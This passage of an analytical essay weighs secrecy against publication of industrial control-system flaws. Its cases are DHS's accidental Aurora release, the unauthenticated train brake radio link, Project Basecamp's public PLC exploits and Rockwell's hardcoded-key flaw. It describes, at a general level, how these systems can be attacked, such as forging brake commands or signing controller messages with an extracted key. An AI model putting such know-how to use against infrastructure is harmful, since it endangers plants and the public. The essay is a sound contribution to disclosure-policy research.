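The secrecy ended because DHS confused two things named Aurora. In *Operation Aurora*, a public records request of 17 May 2014, Ainslie (2014) asked DHS for documents about a hacking campaign against Google and other companies. DHS instead sent documents about the generator finding, 840 pages of them according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Mistakenly Releases 840-pages of Critical Infrastructure Documents Via Mishandled FOIA Request*.

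Control Global's *Aurora and DHS* judged most of those pages to be of little interest, but said several amounted to "a specific hit list" of US critical infrastructure, with information on how to attack it. DHS replied that it had provided "several previously released documents". Federal News Network's *Perry Pederson, Co-Founder & Managing Principal, Langner Group* (2015), which introduces an interview with a former head of DHS's control-system security programme, called the release a huge mistake.

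No attack is publicly known to have resulted from the release in the twelve years since. This is only weak evidence that the release did no harm. EPRI treats a switching error as having the same effects as an attack, so an attack could be mistaken for an accident. People able to carry out an attack may also have lacked a motive, or may already have known enough to do it without the release.

The pages described the out-of-step hazard and listed vulnerable sites. Any power engineer could have explained the hazard, so restricting that information kept little from a capable attacker. The list of sites is much closer to Swire's military case, and DHS had good reason to protect it. DHS restricted both, so engineers outside its briefings went without the test details for seven years, and the list became public anyway.

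### A brake link that cannot tell who is calling

Freight trains used to end in a caboose with crew on board. A small radio device on the last car has replaced it. The device measures the pressure in the brake line and reports it to a unit in the locomotive about every 40 seconds, or at once if something changes (Stephens, 2025, *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*). A command from the locomotive can also make the device apply the brakes.

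According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), the rear device checks such an order with a checksum, which catches garbled messages but does not prove who sent them. Somebody within range of the train who has the right radio equipment could therefore send a brake command. CISA warns that this could stop the train suddenly or make the brakes fail, and rates the flaw, CVE-2025-1727, at 8.1 out of 10 on the older of two scoring scales and 7.2 on the newer.

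The devices are insecure by design, and their flaw is a forever-day. Siemens, one of three affected manufacturers, says no software fix is planned for existing devices because the weakness lies in a standard all three follow. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, maintains that standard. A manufacturer that added authentication on its own would have built a device that could not communicate with other manufacturers' devices.

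Neil Smith, an independent researcher, found the flaw in 2012 while working with ICS-CERT, a government team that preceded CISA. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* describes what happened next, largely from Smith's account. Smith and ICS-CERT tried for several years to get the AAR to fix the link, but they reached no agreement. In January 2016 the *Boston Review* published an article by Bryce Emley based on Smith's findings. Eric Reuter, another researcher, found the flaw in 2018 and presented technical details at the hacker conference DEF CON. Smith submitted the finding again in 2024, and CISA published its advisory on 10 July 2025. Smith had recently learned that somebody reported the same weakness to the AAR in 2005.

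These dates allow a rough check on the rediscovery rate, r, in the model of secrecy and publication. After the 2005 report, two more people found the flaw within 13 years, a rate of about 0.15 a year, somewhat above the higher of the two rates in the table. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single flaw, which became well known partly because people kept finding it, and because the 2016 article may have given Reuter a hint. Even so, a rate of 0.01 looks too low for a device whose messages anyone near a railway line can pick up.

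### Why the railroads waited

Smith said the AAR would not accept the flaw as real until somebody demonstrated it in real life, but also "would not authorize the testing", according to TechSpot's *US rail industry still exposed to decade-old hacking threat, experts warn*. Asking for a demonstration was reasonable, because a laboratory result does not establish how a long train in motion would respond. But nobody should test that on a working railroad without permission, and the AAR was far better placed than Smith to arrange a safe test. If Smith's account is right, the AAR in effect decided to wait when it demanded proof and refused to allow the test. The AAR does not seem to have published its own account of those talks.

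In *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Morris, 2016), Tom Farmer, the AAR's assistant vice president for security, responded to the *Boston Review* for the industry. He told Morris that the article contained many inaccuracies and that no network compromise had ever derailed a freight train. He added that railroads shared information with the FBI and ICS-CERT and had run a joint security committee since 1999.

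Some scepticism about the article was fair. Emley had suggested that hackers might have caused derailments, but Chemical Facility Security News' *Railroad Control System Security* (2016), a blog post that took the concern seriously, noted that many of the suspected attacks were undocumented. The post said this was because companies everywhere are reluctant to discuss such incidents. Farmer's rebuttal was also incomplete. Farmer said that a national laboratory had been involved in testing for almost five years, but was referring to positive train control, a separate safety system that connects train controls to wireless networks, and not to the brake link.

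Government officials have also doubted that the danger is as large as Smith says. Chris Butera of CISA told SecurityWeek that widespread attacks would be hard without many people on the ground, because an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. Smith says that hardware costing less than $500 would work from a long way off, and that an attacker could shut down the whole national railway. Butera's argument is convincing against a national shutdown but much less so against an attack on a few trains. In Poland in 2023, somebody disrupted 20 trains by broadcasting stop commands on a known, unencrypted frequency. That was a different system, and CISA's advisory on the US link, last updated in September 2025, mentions no known exploitation.

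No law seems to have required the railroads to act. Farmer confirmed to Morris that the industry had no formal, industrywide standards for network security, and Chemical Facility Security News called the cybersecurity rules for rail "non-existent". Yet the federal government already regulated the performance, operation and testing of these devices under *49 C.F.R. Subpart E—End-of-Train Devices*, so it had an obvious place to add a security requirement.

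Positive train control shows that a legal duty can make railroads install new equipment, though slowly. Railroads faced a federal deadline, argued that the task was too large to finish in time, and won up to five more years. But by January 2016 they had installed the system on 31% of AAR members' locomotives, while nobody had begun to replace the brake link, which had no deadline.

Secrecy explains little of this delay. The AAR, which could change the standard, had heard of the flaw by 2005, and Butera says that people across the rail sector had understood and monitored it for over a decade. Technical details had been public since 2018, seven years before the advisory. The delay after publication also counts against the claim that publicity forces vendors to act, although the AAR may be unusually hard to pressure. Its members are the railroads, so the customers are largely the same companies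 that control the standard, and no buyer can threaten to go elsewhere. Delays like this one help explain why the Project Basecamp researchers deliberately published attacks.

The eventual advisory gave railroads little they could use. CISA recommended keeping control equipment off the internet, putting it behind firewalls and using secure remote access, none of which stops a radio signal sent from beside the track. Siemens said it could offer no countermeasures for its products. Hardly any compensating controls seem to exist for this flaw.

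### The replacement

The remedy is new equipment. In April 2025, three months before the advisory, the AAR chose a new radio standard for the link. Ondas (2025), the company that led the standard's development, estimated that more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear units would need upgrades, and expected these to begin in 2026. Ondas hopes to supply the equipment, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

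Its announcement focuses on longer trains, radio interference and reliability, and lists better security as one benefit among several. The choice came before the advisory, so the advisory can't have caused it, though Smith's renewed report in 2024 may have contributed. The AAR's own statement, printed in full in Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, promises improved communication and reliability but never mentions the flaw directly.

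From outside the industry, the work still seems far from done. In December 2025 Ondas appointed a former railroad executive to the board of its network business to help speed adoption of the standard. Neither Ondas nor the AAR appears to have published a count of upgraded units. Until a railroad replaces both ends of the link, its trains presumably keep the old weakness.

The demonstration the AAR once asked for has now more or less taken place. HSToday's *DHS S&T Project CHARIOT Tests Railway Communications to Improve Cyber Resilience* describes government researchers testing the link on moving, full-size rail cars in Colorado, with AAR representatives taking part. According to the article, the industry is updating its standards, and the Federal Railroad Administration is using the results to prepare a guide to assessing and reducing the risk, which may finally give railroads something they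 can do while they wait for new devices.

In 404 Media's *Hackers Can Remotely Trigger the Brakes on American Trains*, Smith said that everything needed for the attack was already on the internet and that "AI could even build it for you". If so, attackers would learn almost nothing new from a report that an AI system had found this flaw. A working attack produced by the same system would help them more, because they could skip the part Smith found hard, learning what each piece of a message meant.

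### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

Two cases chosen for their long delays can't show how vendors usually respond to disclosure, but economists have studied larger samples of ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested whether vendors patched a flaw sooner once the public knew about it. It combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that passes flaw reports to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a website that tracked flaws.

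Researchers usually study this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live under different treatments. Here a flaw "survives" until its vendor releases a patch, and the analysis estimates how disclosure changes the chance of a patch, allowing for other differences between flaws. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors 2.37 times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and severe flaws got patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the journal version, published four years later.

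The effect is large but hard to measure. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted the group's data, which it dates to 2001–2003, as simple survival curves and questioned the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. These curves don't adjust for severity or type of vendor, so they can easily mislead. Researchers also sometimes go public because a vendor is slow, as Smith did, and such cases make disclosure look less effective than it is.

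A later study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute covered 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that releasing exploits before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and created no sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem. Both this finding and the seemingly contradictory one from Arora and colleagues can be right, because the later study concerned exploit code and theirs concerned disclosure of the flaw. A flaw report may be enough to embarrass a vendor into acting, in which case adding a working attack mainly helps attackers.

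Neither study's results apply well to a controller that nobody can patch. Disclosure multiplies the chance of a patch by 2.37, which makes no difference when the defect is in the hardware and that chance is zero. The brake link is slightly different because a remedy exists, but it requires a committee to rewrite a standard, several manufacturers to build units that meet it, and the railroads to buy tens of thousands of them. By contrast, a vendor in the early 2000s could often fix its own code without asking anyone.

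The studies by Arora and colleagues also measure only when the vendor releases a patch, and for plant equipment the longer wait is usually between release and installation. Getting a patch 29 days sooner is valuable for a web browser that updates itself overnight, but 29 days is about 0.3% of the life of a controller that runs for 25 years, and less time than many owners wait for their next outage.

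One of the group's smaller findings may apply better to industrial equipment. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which Arora and colleagues thought might reflect the centre's closer contacts with vendors and the value of its analysis. If the same holds for industrial equipment, a warning from a trusted body could achieve more than the same facts in a magazine or a conference talk. The brake link only partly fits this pattern, since ICS-CERT backed Smith for years without success.

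Arora and colleagues did not set out to measure how many more owners shield or replace their devices once they know of a flaw. The Aurora case offers only slight evidence, and it is discouraging. The utilities were warned privately and could buy a protective device, but most apparently did not buy one.

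## Project Basecamp, which published attacks on purpose

By January 2012, American utilities had known about Aurora for almost five years and had apparently done little about it. Dale Peterson, who founded the control-system security consultancy Digital Bond, thought the whole industry had been just as slow to deal with insecure PLCs. He responded with Project Basecamp, in which six volunteers looked for flaws in widely used controllers. Digital Bond then helped release tools for attacking those controllers without first telling the vendors or the government.

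### What the volunteers released

Reid Wightman, who led the project, presented the results on 19 January at S4, Digital Bond's conference in Miami Beach. The team had tested GE's D20ME, Koyo's DirectLOGIC, Rockwell's ControlLogix and MicroLogix, Schneider Electric's Modicon Quantum and the Schweitzer SEL-2032. A seventh device, the SCADAPack from Control Microsystems, stopped working early on. Peterson wrote in *PLC Security* that in the other six, the researchers found backdoors, poorly stored passwords, and ways to change both the control program and the firmware. Wightman said in *Everyday machines vulnerable to hacking* (2012) that most of the researchers needed only a day to break into their controllers.

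Conference talks about flaws were common by then, but Basecamp was unusual in also releasing attack modules for Metasploit, the public testing toolkit. Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012) announced the first module on the day of the talk and reported more than a million Metasploit downloads a year. By February the project had released exploits for products from GE, Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Koyo, according to Krebs on Security (2012). Tenable (2012), which makes vulnerability scanners, also released checks that owners could use to find the same weaknesses in their own plants.

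Digital Bond kept publishing this way. In April, ICS-CERT reported that Wightman had disclosed flaws in a WAGO controller, again without coordination. In October, the company described a backdoor in CODESYS, a component that 261 manufacturers built into their products. Wightman tried it on two PLCs and could halt both without logging in.

### Why Peterson published

Peterson hoped for a "Firesheep moment", named after a browser add-on that let anyone in a coffee shop take over other customers' Facebook or Twitter sessions. Researchers had disclosed the problem more than two years earlier, but the websites had not fixed it. Once anybody could exploit it with a few clicks, users complained so loudly that the websites soon offered encrypted connections and, some months later, made them the default.

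After another expert described the goal as shaming the vendors, Peterson explained in *Project Basecamp* that he did not expect to shame them. The modules were for demonstrations in which an engineer or consultant could show a plant's executives how easily an intruder could take over a controller. He hoped the executives would then demand secure products and pay to replace the old ones. Coordinated disclosure seemed pointless to him because the vendors and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had known about many of the weaknesses for ten years and almost nothing had changed.

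His "extreme example" was the GE D20ME, a device widely used in critical infrastructure. Its processor dated from 1987, and its operating system had reached end of life in 1999. GE was still selling the device, for around $15,000 according to Threatpost's *(Not) making the grade*. The company had said in a September 2010 service bulletin that it would not address the security issues. GE replied that customers could turn on a layer of password protection, but this offered little reassurance because the first Basecamp module was for retrieving the D20's passwords.

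Peterson blamed GE, customers who had not demanded better, consultants who had accepted fragile equipment, and governments that had kept quiet. He also blamed himself, because Digital Bond had worked in the field for the whole decade and had agreed that outsiders shouldn't know how bad things were.

Wightman had another reason, based on timing. He expected someone to misuse the tools soon, and admitted to losing sleep over it. But he thought early attacks would be "quite lame", because wrecking a plant takes knowledge of the plant as well as of the controller. He took that lesson from Stuxnet, the malware that had sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Attackers might have that knowledge in five or ten years, and nothing would stop them if controllers had not changed by then. A few clumsy incidents in 2012 could force vendors to act before then.

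This is a real argument for publishing early, but acting on it puts other people's plants at risk. It assumes that the early attacks will do little enough harm to be tolerable but still alarm owners into changing what they buy. It also assumes that owners can replace their equipment before attackers catch up, which most could not do because their controllers last 25 years or more.

### The objections

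The conference audience responded enthusiastically to the talk, according to Threatpost's *More from Basecamp*, but Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT questioned the decision to go public before notifying vendors. The next day ICS-CERT issued five alerts, one general and four on individual vendors (Chemical Facility Security News, 2012). In the general alert, *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, the agency warned that the GE modules could let less skilled people attack the devices, and that free search engines would help them find targets. It told owners to keep controllers off the internet, put them behind firewalls and separate them from office networks, which was sound advice that owners could have followed without any of the exploits.

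Control System Security's *Project Basecamp*, a blogger's account of a two-hour debate at a DHS conference that spring, describes plant operators arguing that nobody could fit modern protection to 20-year-old equipment, so obscurity had some value, and that putting flaws into automated attack tools reduced it. The blogger was sceptical, writing that "You can't reduce the cost of compromise below zero", because anyone who could reach these controllers could already send them commands.

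That reply is convincing only if the attacker knows how to write a command the equipment will accept. Many don't, and the modules brought some of them into Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

Jake Brodsky and Joel Langill also criticized Basecamp for focusing on individual controllers, arguing that owners should judge the security of the whole system. Peterson answered in *Insecure By Design* that a feature that lets an engineer reprogram a PLC without identification lets an attacker do the same. Bob Radvanovsky, who had worked with Brodsky to find about half a million control-system devices reachable from the internet, agreed that vendors needed prodding. But he told Krebs on Security that regulated owners have to follow set procedures for every change, and that there were safer ways to alert them than publishing attacks. Radvanovsky and Brodsky had given their list to DHS and left the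 department to contact the owners.

In 2017, Robert M. Lee, the founder of Dragos (not the Lee who wrote for Talos), made a related objection to how two security firms had publicized demonstration malware they had just written for industrial equipment. CRITIFENCE had published an article on its "ClearEnergy" ransomware without saying that it had built the ransomware itself, so readers thought criminals were using it. Applied Risk had acknowledged writing its "Scythe" ransomware, but as far as Lee could tell it had not arranged a public advisory, so owners didn't know which devices were at risk.

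Lee called both firms irresponsible. Plants can take two or three years to install a patch, he wrote, and demonstration malware shows attackers what they could do and why they might want to. He wanted researchers to go to the vendor first, then to owners and ICS-CERT if the vendor refused to act, and to publish only after an advisory. Dragos has a commercial interest in earning the trust of vendors and owners, but the advice is sensible. Basecamp went against most of it, yet Lee did not mention the project and named Digital Bond among the firms that had disclosed flaws at conferences "very well". He may have been thinking of the firm's other work.

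Lee and Wightman disagreed about how much attackers already knew. Lee wrote that the claim that they know already "is wrong in most cases". Wightman had "zero doubt" that governments had found the Basecamp flaws long before. The general weakness was public by October 2003, when Peterson blogged about demonstrations that PLCs lacked authentication (Peterson, 2012). So Wightman's point probably holds for a flaw report on the D20. Lee's objection is stronger against the Metasploit modules, because a hobbyist who had heard in 2003 that PLCs lacked authentication still couldn't have attacked one.

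### Whether vendors added authentication

Basecamp changed how the US government talked about these weaknesses. By Wightman's account, ICS-CERT had stopped counting designed-in features as vulnerabilities before Basecamp, and he suspected that vendors had pressured it. Under that definition, his D20 tools weren't exploits, because they used functions that GE's configuration software relied on. In its alerts on Basecamp, ICS-CERT called the same features vulnerabilities. A decade later, CISA (2022) issued advisories about Forescout's OT:ICEFALL findings, which it attributed to insecure-by-design practices.

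The equipment changed much less. Within weeks Peterson was asking "Where is the outrage?", according to exida's *How should you react to news of PLC security vulnerabilities?* Some vendors said they would fix the flaws only in future generations of hardware. In November 2012 Peterson wrote of the industry's "complete failure" to deal with insecure PLCs. Ten months was too short for a fair test. But in 2021 his podcast, Unsolicited Response, republished a debate from 2014 because he thought the industry still disagreed about whether the lack of authentication was urgent and could be fixed soon.

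In 2022 Forescout's researchers asked what had changed since Basecamp. They credited the project with raising awareness, according to Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments*, but found 56 more flaws of the same kind in products from ten manufacturers. This is good evidence that insecure design persisted. It is weak evidence about whether the vendors that Basecamp embarrassed had improved, because none of the nine manufacturers SecurityWeek named had made a device on the Basecamp list. The researchers were also looking for insecure products, so their results don't measure what share of new controllers had become safer.

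Several large companies probably already had secure controllers or were working on them in 2012, as Wightman said at the time. Still, Schneider Electric left the encrypted channel for its meters off by default, whereas the websites that Firesheep exposed had made encryption the default within months. The blogger at the DHS conference predicted in 2012 that the use of unauthenticated protocols would begin to decline within ten to fifteen years, or by 2027 at the latest. That forecast now looks about right or slightly optimistic.

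The comparison with Firesheep was weak from the start because Facebook could give every user encryption by enabling it on its own servers. GE could not secure the D20 without breaking the software that configured it, and any owner who bought a replacement would have to test it with the rest of the plant.

Peterson's plan also needed customers who wanted authentication. At the DHS conference, vendors said they would love to sell it, but plant operators objected. The operators wanted obvious holes such as fixed passwords closed, but they expected strong authentication to bring costs, delays and operational trouble. They also thought separating their networks was protection enough. A demonstration might have frightened an executive into overruling the engineers. If that happened often, it led to little replacement, judging by the low rates Dodson and colleagues measured several years later.

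### Whether attackers used the modules

No public report seems to link an attack on a plant to the Basecamp modules. On 3 February 2012, two weeks after the conference, ICS-CERT warned of attacks on critical infrastructure, and ICS-CERT (2012) mentioned them in the same article as Basecamp. But those attackers were guessing passwords for SSH, a general remote-login service, a method unrelated to the modules.

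Wightman's prediction of early misuse seems to have been wrong, and the critics' fears exaggerated, at least for the first years. Neither conclusion is certain, because Wightman pointed out that many of the Basecamp devices kept no log of the attacks his team had found, so an owner whose D20 failed might never have learned why. His longer-term worry has proved more accurate. Attackers in 2026 are using public code with AI help against controllers that still accept unauthenticated commands.

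Basecamp doesn't appear to have made publishing exploits more common. Dragos examined industrial flaws published from 2010 to April 2021. In *Examining ICS/OT Exploits*, Baines reports that the share with a public exploit fell from 38% in 2011 to 20% in 2012 and 12% in 2013. One prolific researcher, Luigi Auriemma, was involved in about 90% of the exploits published in 2011, which explains some of the fall. The share later rose to 18% in 2019, then dropped to 8% in 2020.

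### How many published flaws attackers use

The Dragos study is the best historical record of what happens to published industrial exploits. It covered more than 3,000 flaws, of which more than 400 had at least one public exploit, with nearly 600 exploits in all. Dragos knew of attackers using 54 of the flaws that had public exploits. Baines gives this as "just under 10%", which fits the number of exploits, but 54 is about 13% of the roughly 400 flaws with public exploits and less than 2% of all the flaws studied.

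Many of the exploits were of little use to an attacker. Almost 30% needed something unlikely in a plant, such as an operator clicking a malicious link. Researchers often published them only to explain their own discoveries. Baines calls these "vanity exploits". Leaving them out raises the median time between disclosure and the first exploit from about zero to 24 days.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, across software of all kinds, and 1,363 exploited ones, or about 1.4%. EmberOT's count for serious industrial flaws gives a similar rate of 1.3%. These low rates don't by themselves show that publishing a flaw is nearly always harmless.

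The low rates show that attackers ignore most flaws. An owner with one maintenance window a year can therefore skip most advisories, and a researcher who publishes a randomly chosen flaw is unlikely to cause an attack. But the rate partly depends on how many flaws researchers find. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows VulnCheck's figure falling from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026, while the number of exploited flaws kept rising. AI tools were finding new flaws faster than attackers were exploiting them. VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November, more than 50% above the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) recorded for all of 2025.

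The 1.4% also only approximates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw, because VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly seen in attacks by the number newly published in the same period, and the two groups only partly overlap. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure. Such late attacks matter more for controllers, which are likely to still be unpatched. A third of the exploited flaws in early 2026 were in systems for managing websites, so the figure describes website software better than it describes industrial equipment.

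Counts of exploited flaws also depend heavily on who compiles them. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google recorded 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026. VulnCheck listed 495 exploited flaws in the first six months, partly because it included older ones. Official lists can also omit flaws that researchers have seen attackers use. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, found attackers using eight flaws in decoy copies of a medical records system that VulnCheck had set up, and none of the eight was in CISA's catalogue.

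Few people run decoys or monitoring at the controller level, so Baines called the industrial rate a floor. Dragos saw most exploitation among the servers and remote-access systems above the controllers, where monitoring is better. If observers had caught only one exploited flaw in five, the true number would have been 270 instead of 54. Attackers may also have had less need for controller exploits, because an intruder on an engineering workstation can use the programming software already installed there.

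An attack that uses a controller's normal commands may not count as exploiting a flaw. Forescout's head of security research told SecurityWeek that most industrial malware, including Industroyer and Triton, takes advantage of insecure design rather than programming errors. There could therefore be a good deal of successful sabotage even if few flaws are counted as exploited.

Learning whether releasing exploits causes attacks requires comparing flaws that have public exploits with similar flaws that don't. The Dragos study doesn't allow this comparison because all 54 of its cases had public exploits. Even a count that included both groups would be hard to interpret, because attackers and researchers both tend to choose flaws that are easy to use and affect popular products.

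## A Rockwell flaw that cannot be patched, published in 2021 and exploited by 2026

Attackers are known to have used only a small share of published industrial flaws. One they have used is CVE-2021-22681, a flaw in Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers that the company says cannot be fixed with a patch. Researchers reported it privately in 2019, Rockwell published it in February 2021, and the US government listed it as exploited in March 2026.

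### One key for every workstation

Engineers program Logix controllers with Rockwell's design software, Studio 5000 Logix Designer or the older RSLogix 5000. Rockwell put a secret cryptographic key inside the software so that controllers could distinguish it from other programs on the network. Claroty, one of the flaw's finders, explains in its post *Critical Authentication Bypass in Rockwell Software* that the software signs its messages with the key and the controller checks the signature before accepting them.

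Someone who extracts the key from a single copy of the software can sign messages that almost any Logix controller will accept. The attacker can then use their own program to impersonate an engineer's workstation, copy or replace the control program, and install new firmware. They still have to reach the controller over a network, but they don't need a password. CISA rated the flaw 10 out of 10 in *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers (Update A)* (2021) and said that exploiting it took little skill.

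Rockwell Automation's advisory, *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), doesn't explain why a patch can't help, but the design suggests a reason. If Rockwell changed the key, it would have to put the new one in the software too, where someone else could extract it. Controllers already in plants would also presumably reject software that no longer used the old key. A lasting fix has to give each plant its own credentials, which a vendor can't do for its customers by sending out an update.

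Rockwell lists 18 affected controller lines, including GuardLogix, which handles safety functions such as emergency stops. One of the 18, the ControlLogix 5590, was not on CISA's list in 2021. So replacing an old Logix controller with a later model doesn't necessarily remove the flaw, although later models have better protections.

### From a private report to known attacks

Claroty told Rockwell about the flaw in 2019, and the advisories came out on 25 February 2021, so owners went more than a year without a warning. Both advisories also credited Kaspersky and a laboratory at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea, which had found the flaw independently. At the time, CISA knew of no public exploit for the flaw.

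On 21 May 2024, Rockwell Automation (2024) urged customers to take controllers off the public internet immediately, citing "heightened world tensions". This flaw was first on its list of seven to guard against. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 5 March 2026. According to GCVE's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), the entry set a deadline of 26 March to apply the vendor's protections, or to stop using the product if there were none. The deadline applied to federal agencies, which own few of the country's pumps. On 20 March, Rockwell Automation (2026) warned all its customers of possible activity against its controllers and referred them again to the 2021 advisory.

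Rockwell has not described the attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks*. Nobody outside the investigation can tell who the victims were, what the attackers changed or when they started. The exploitation became known five years after the flaw was published, but the first attack could have come much earlier.

Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) attributes the exploitation to Iranian-affiliated attackers who disrupted American plants from March 2026, but acknowledges that this link comes from outside research. The US government's advisory on the campaign, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), doesn't name a particular flaw. It describes attackers who connected to misconfigured controllers with the manufacturers'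 own programming software. Tenable may be right, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether these attackers exploited the Rockwell flaw.

### What publication gave owners

Most of the controllers already had the cheapest protection built in, a physical key switch. According to Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, the switch on a ControlLogix controller has three positions, Run, Remote and Program. In Remote, an engineer, or someone impersonating one, can change the controller's mode from a workstation. In Run, the controller rejects remote changes to its program, regardless of who signs them.

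The switch costs nothing to use, but it is inconvenient because somebody has to go to the controller before and after every update. For a remote pumping station, that could mean a long drive. The FBI also advises owners to check the program before turning the switch, because the Run position locks in the existing program, including anything an intruder has already added.

CIP Security, an extension of the network protocol that Logix controllers use, provides more thorough protection. It authenticates each connection with certificates or keys that the owner manages, so the key inside the design software is no longer enough. Rockwell Automation says that CIP Security remediates the flaw if owners deploy it properly. Some controllers support it directly, while others need an extra communication module or a proxy, a separate box between the workstation and the controller. The remaining models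 have at most the switch.

| Controllers | Physical switch | CIP Security |
|---|---|---|
| ControlLogix 5590, and 5580 with firmware version 32 or later | Yes | Through the controller's own port or an added module |
| ControlLogix 5580 with version 31, and 5570 with version 31 or later | Yes | Through an added module |
| CompactLogix 5380 and 5370 | Yes | Through a separate proxy |
| GuardLogix, Compact GuardLogix, FlexLogix, DriveLogix, CompactLogix 1768, 1769 and 5480, and older ControlLogix | Yes | No option listed |
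| SoftLogix 5800 | No | No option listed |

For the SoftLogix 5800, which runs as software on an ordinary computer, Rockwell can only refer owners to its network design guide. The proxy was added to the list of protections in May 2021, about ten weeks after the advisory was published. Ten weeks is a short time to develop industrial hardware, so the advisory probably didn't prompt Rockwell to build the proxy, but it gave owners a reason to consider one.

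Rockwell also told owners to watch for changes to their controllers' programs, using the controller's log or a change-detection feature in the design software. The newest models can send an alert to a central log. Monitoring detects a change only after somebody has made it, but an owner with a clean copy of the program could then restore the original.

### How many owners acted

Nobody seems to have published a count of owners who turned the switch or deployed CIP Security, so the evidence is indirect, and for CIP Security it is discouraging. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes CISA's interviews with owners in five sectors, including water and energy. The owners raised much the same objections about cost and disruption as the plant operators who debated Project Basecamp in 2012. Most also found certificates hard to manage, and some feared that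 an expired one would block a critical safety message.

These interviews covered secure protocols in general, some of which date from the early 2000s. A warning about one Rockwell key probably did not overcome objections that owners have held for more than a decade.

There is less evidence on whether owners turned the switch. In the 2026 campaign, the attackers altered reusable pieces of code in Rockwell controllers' programs, which suggests that the victims had left their switches in another position or had controllers without one. But a few victims are not enough to show what most owners did, especially since owners who turned the switch are the least likely to appear in an incident report.

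Owners have at least taken many Rockwell controllers off the internet. Forescout (2026) found that the number of reachable devices fell from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026, or just under 10% a year. Not all of this decline is due to the advisory. The count starts almost a year before the advisory was published, Rockwell had been telling customers to disconnect their controllers since 2018, and many of the devices counted don't have the flaw.

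It is hard to say how many exposed controllers have the flaw. SecurityWeek found nearly 6,000 Rockwell devices online in March 2026, and Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) gives 5,219 in April, about three-quarters of them in the United States. By August, Forescout's count was 4,407. Of these, 58% belonged to the MicroLogix family, which the flaw doesn't affect, and 30% to the CompactLogix 1769 and ControlLogix 5590 families, which it does. These figures suggest that between 1,300 and 1,800 of the reachable devices could have the flaw. The switch protects an unknown number of them.

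Even that range is rough. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, analyzed the American data for the security company Flare and found that several listed devices often belonged to one site. Some of the devices were decoys, and removing them cut the apparent number of ControlLogix controllers by more than a third. But about half the devices were online only some of the time, so a scan on any one day missed many of them. Scans also miss every controller on a plant's private network, where an intruder who got past the firewall could still use the key.

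### Whether secrecy would have helped

Someone who favours withholding can point out that publication helped attackers more than it helped many owners. Anyone who read the advisories learned that the design software contained a key worth looking for. Owners received no patch, and for most of the affected product lines they received only advice about a switch, which an unknown number of them followed. Attackers later used the flaw. If they learned of it from the advisories, some of their victims might have been safer had the flaw not been published.

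But the attackers may not have needed the advisories. Three groups had found the flaw by early 2021, and a capable attacker could have found it too. According to SecurityWeek, Rockwell and CISA warned in 2023 that an unnamed, advanced hacking group had developed an exploit for a different Rockwell flaw. So at least one advanced group was studying these products closely enough to write its own tools.

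Attackers may not have needed to extract the key, because every genuine copy of the design software contains it. An intruder who obtains the software can connect to a poorly protected controller, as the attackers in the FBI's advisory did. If a plant has no further protection, the flaw gives an attacker little that the equipment doesn't already allow, as with the controllers that are insecure by design. The flaw matters more to an attacker who wants to automate an attack without Rockwell's software. It also matters more to owners who had installed FactoryTalk Security, Rockwell's system of user logins and permissions. Rockwell warned that someone with the key might get around those logins.

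As a compromise, Rockwell could have told owners to turn the switch without mentioning the key. This would have protected most controllers from remote reprogramming and given attackers no hint. But owners who trusted FactoryTalk Security would have had no reason to think they needed anything else. An unexplained instruction that makes every update more awkward is also easy to ignore, and the utilities that received the Aurora warning ignored it even though it came with an explanation.

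### How often other people find the same flaw

The case for secrecy depends heavily on whether it was unusual for three groups to find the same flaw. The advisories don't give the order in which they found it, but if Claroty was first, the other two followed within 26 months, a rate of at least about one rediscovery a year. For the flaw in the train brake link, the rate was only about 0.15 a year. Each rate comes from a single case, and Rockwell's controllers attract more researchers than most.

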